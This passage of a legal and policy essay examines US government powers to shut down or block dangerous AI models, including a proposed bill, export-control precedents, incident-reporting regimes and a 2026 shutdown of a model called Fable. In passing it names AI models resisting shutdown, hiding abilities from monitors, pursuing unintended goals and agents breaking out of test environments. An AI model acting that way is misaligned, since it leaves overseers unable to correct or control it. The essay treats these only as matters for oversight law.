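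A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, which would not suspend the order, and 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill covers models that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, made by companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from such models.

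Covered incidents include a model resisting a shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors, pursuing goals its developer did not intend, or acting in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. These count only if they happen outside testing, so the bill would not have helped with the developer's report of July 2024, in which the danger had appeared only in tests and the model had no users. Even after a release, the government would have had to wait for an attack. It might then have faced a dispute over whether a model had behaved in an "unintended" way if it answered a terrorist's questions as it was built to do.

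Rep. Lieu wrote the bill mainly for models that escape control. In *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, a report from his office, he says the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut such models down. This implies that its current authority is unclear, which is a fair reading of the Fable episode. But the government may already have the authority, since Congress often passes laws to settle a doubt.

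A similar inference can be drawn about export controls. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend those controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, and Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power. Courts are wary of such evidence. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), the Supreme Court called a proposal that never became law "a particularly dangerous ground" for interpreting an earlier statute. But in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it counted Congress's repeated refusal to enact a similar program against the agency. If Congress considers shutdown powers for years and never grants them, a company challenging a letter like the one Anthropic received will have a better case.

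A law that let the government act on a report of a dangerous model would need a trigger that works before release. The Atlantic Council article proposes some parts of such a law: public criteria for the abilities that prompt a review, a written finding by the government, notice to Congress within 48 hours, and orders that expire after 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence. But the finding would have to show "broad, ongoing harm," which an unreleased model cannot have caused. Anthropic said in its statement on the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process.

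### Was reporting without a stop power toothless?

In the 2024 case, officials would have learned that a company was about to give the public a tool for making biological weapons, but no existing statute clearly covered it. Critics of reporting on its own can point to this gap. In remarks published by the Institute for Law & AI after a series of AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026, the institute's Mackenzie Arnold called for mandatory incident reports together with powers to investigate and "well-defined government response capabilities." Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has only blunt tools and no proportionate remedies.

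The opposite view is that a government that knows about a danger can usually find a way to act. Rozenshtein quotes the former judge James Baker, who observed that having a power available is sometimes enough leverage to get a result by consultation. Events in June 2026 support Baker. Commerce used a novel legal theory to take two leading models offline in one evening without publishing a reason, and the next company it asked for a delay agreed.

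In the February dispute, by contrast, Anthropic refused despite a Title I threat and the risk to its Pentagon contract. It complied in June, when it was under an order backed by criminal penalties. A threat seems to work better when the company believes that officials can carry it out quickly and when complying does not mean giving up a principle. A developer asked to hold back a model because of a biological weapons risk would have had little principle to defend, so a request would probably have succeeded in most cases.

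The government had real leverage over a large American company that planned to run the model on its own servers, sell it abroad and stay on good terms with Washington. All the companies that probably received the January 2024 survey had at least some reason to care about good relations with the government. The government had much less leverage over a developer determined to publish its model's weights, which is the release that would have done the most lasting harm.

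Reporting would have improved the government's position in one respect, by warning it earlier. In June 2026 officials learned of the reported flaw in Fable after Anthropic had released it, and the shutdown disrupted customers around the world. A report in July 2024 would have given officials a month to persuade the developer, write a careful letter or prepare a lawsuit, with the company's test results as evidence.

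But giving officials more power to act on reports would have made it riskier for companies to write candid ones. The Atlantic Council article warns that companies may stop sharing information voluntarily if it can trigger enforcement. A mandatory survey reduces that problem but does not remove it, because a developer that feared officials would block a launch could lawfully have skipped testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons.
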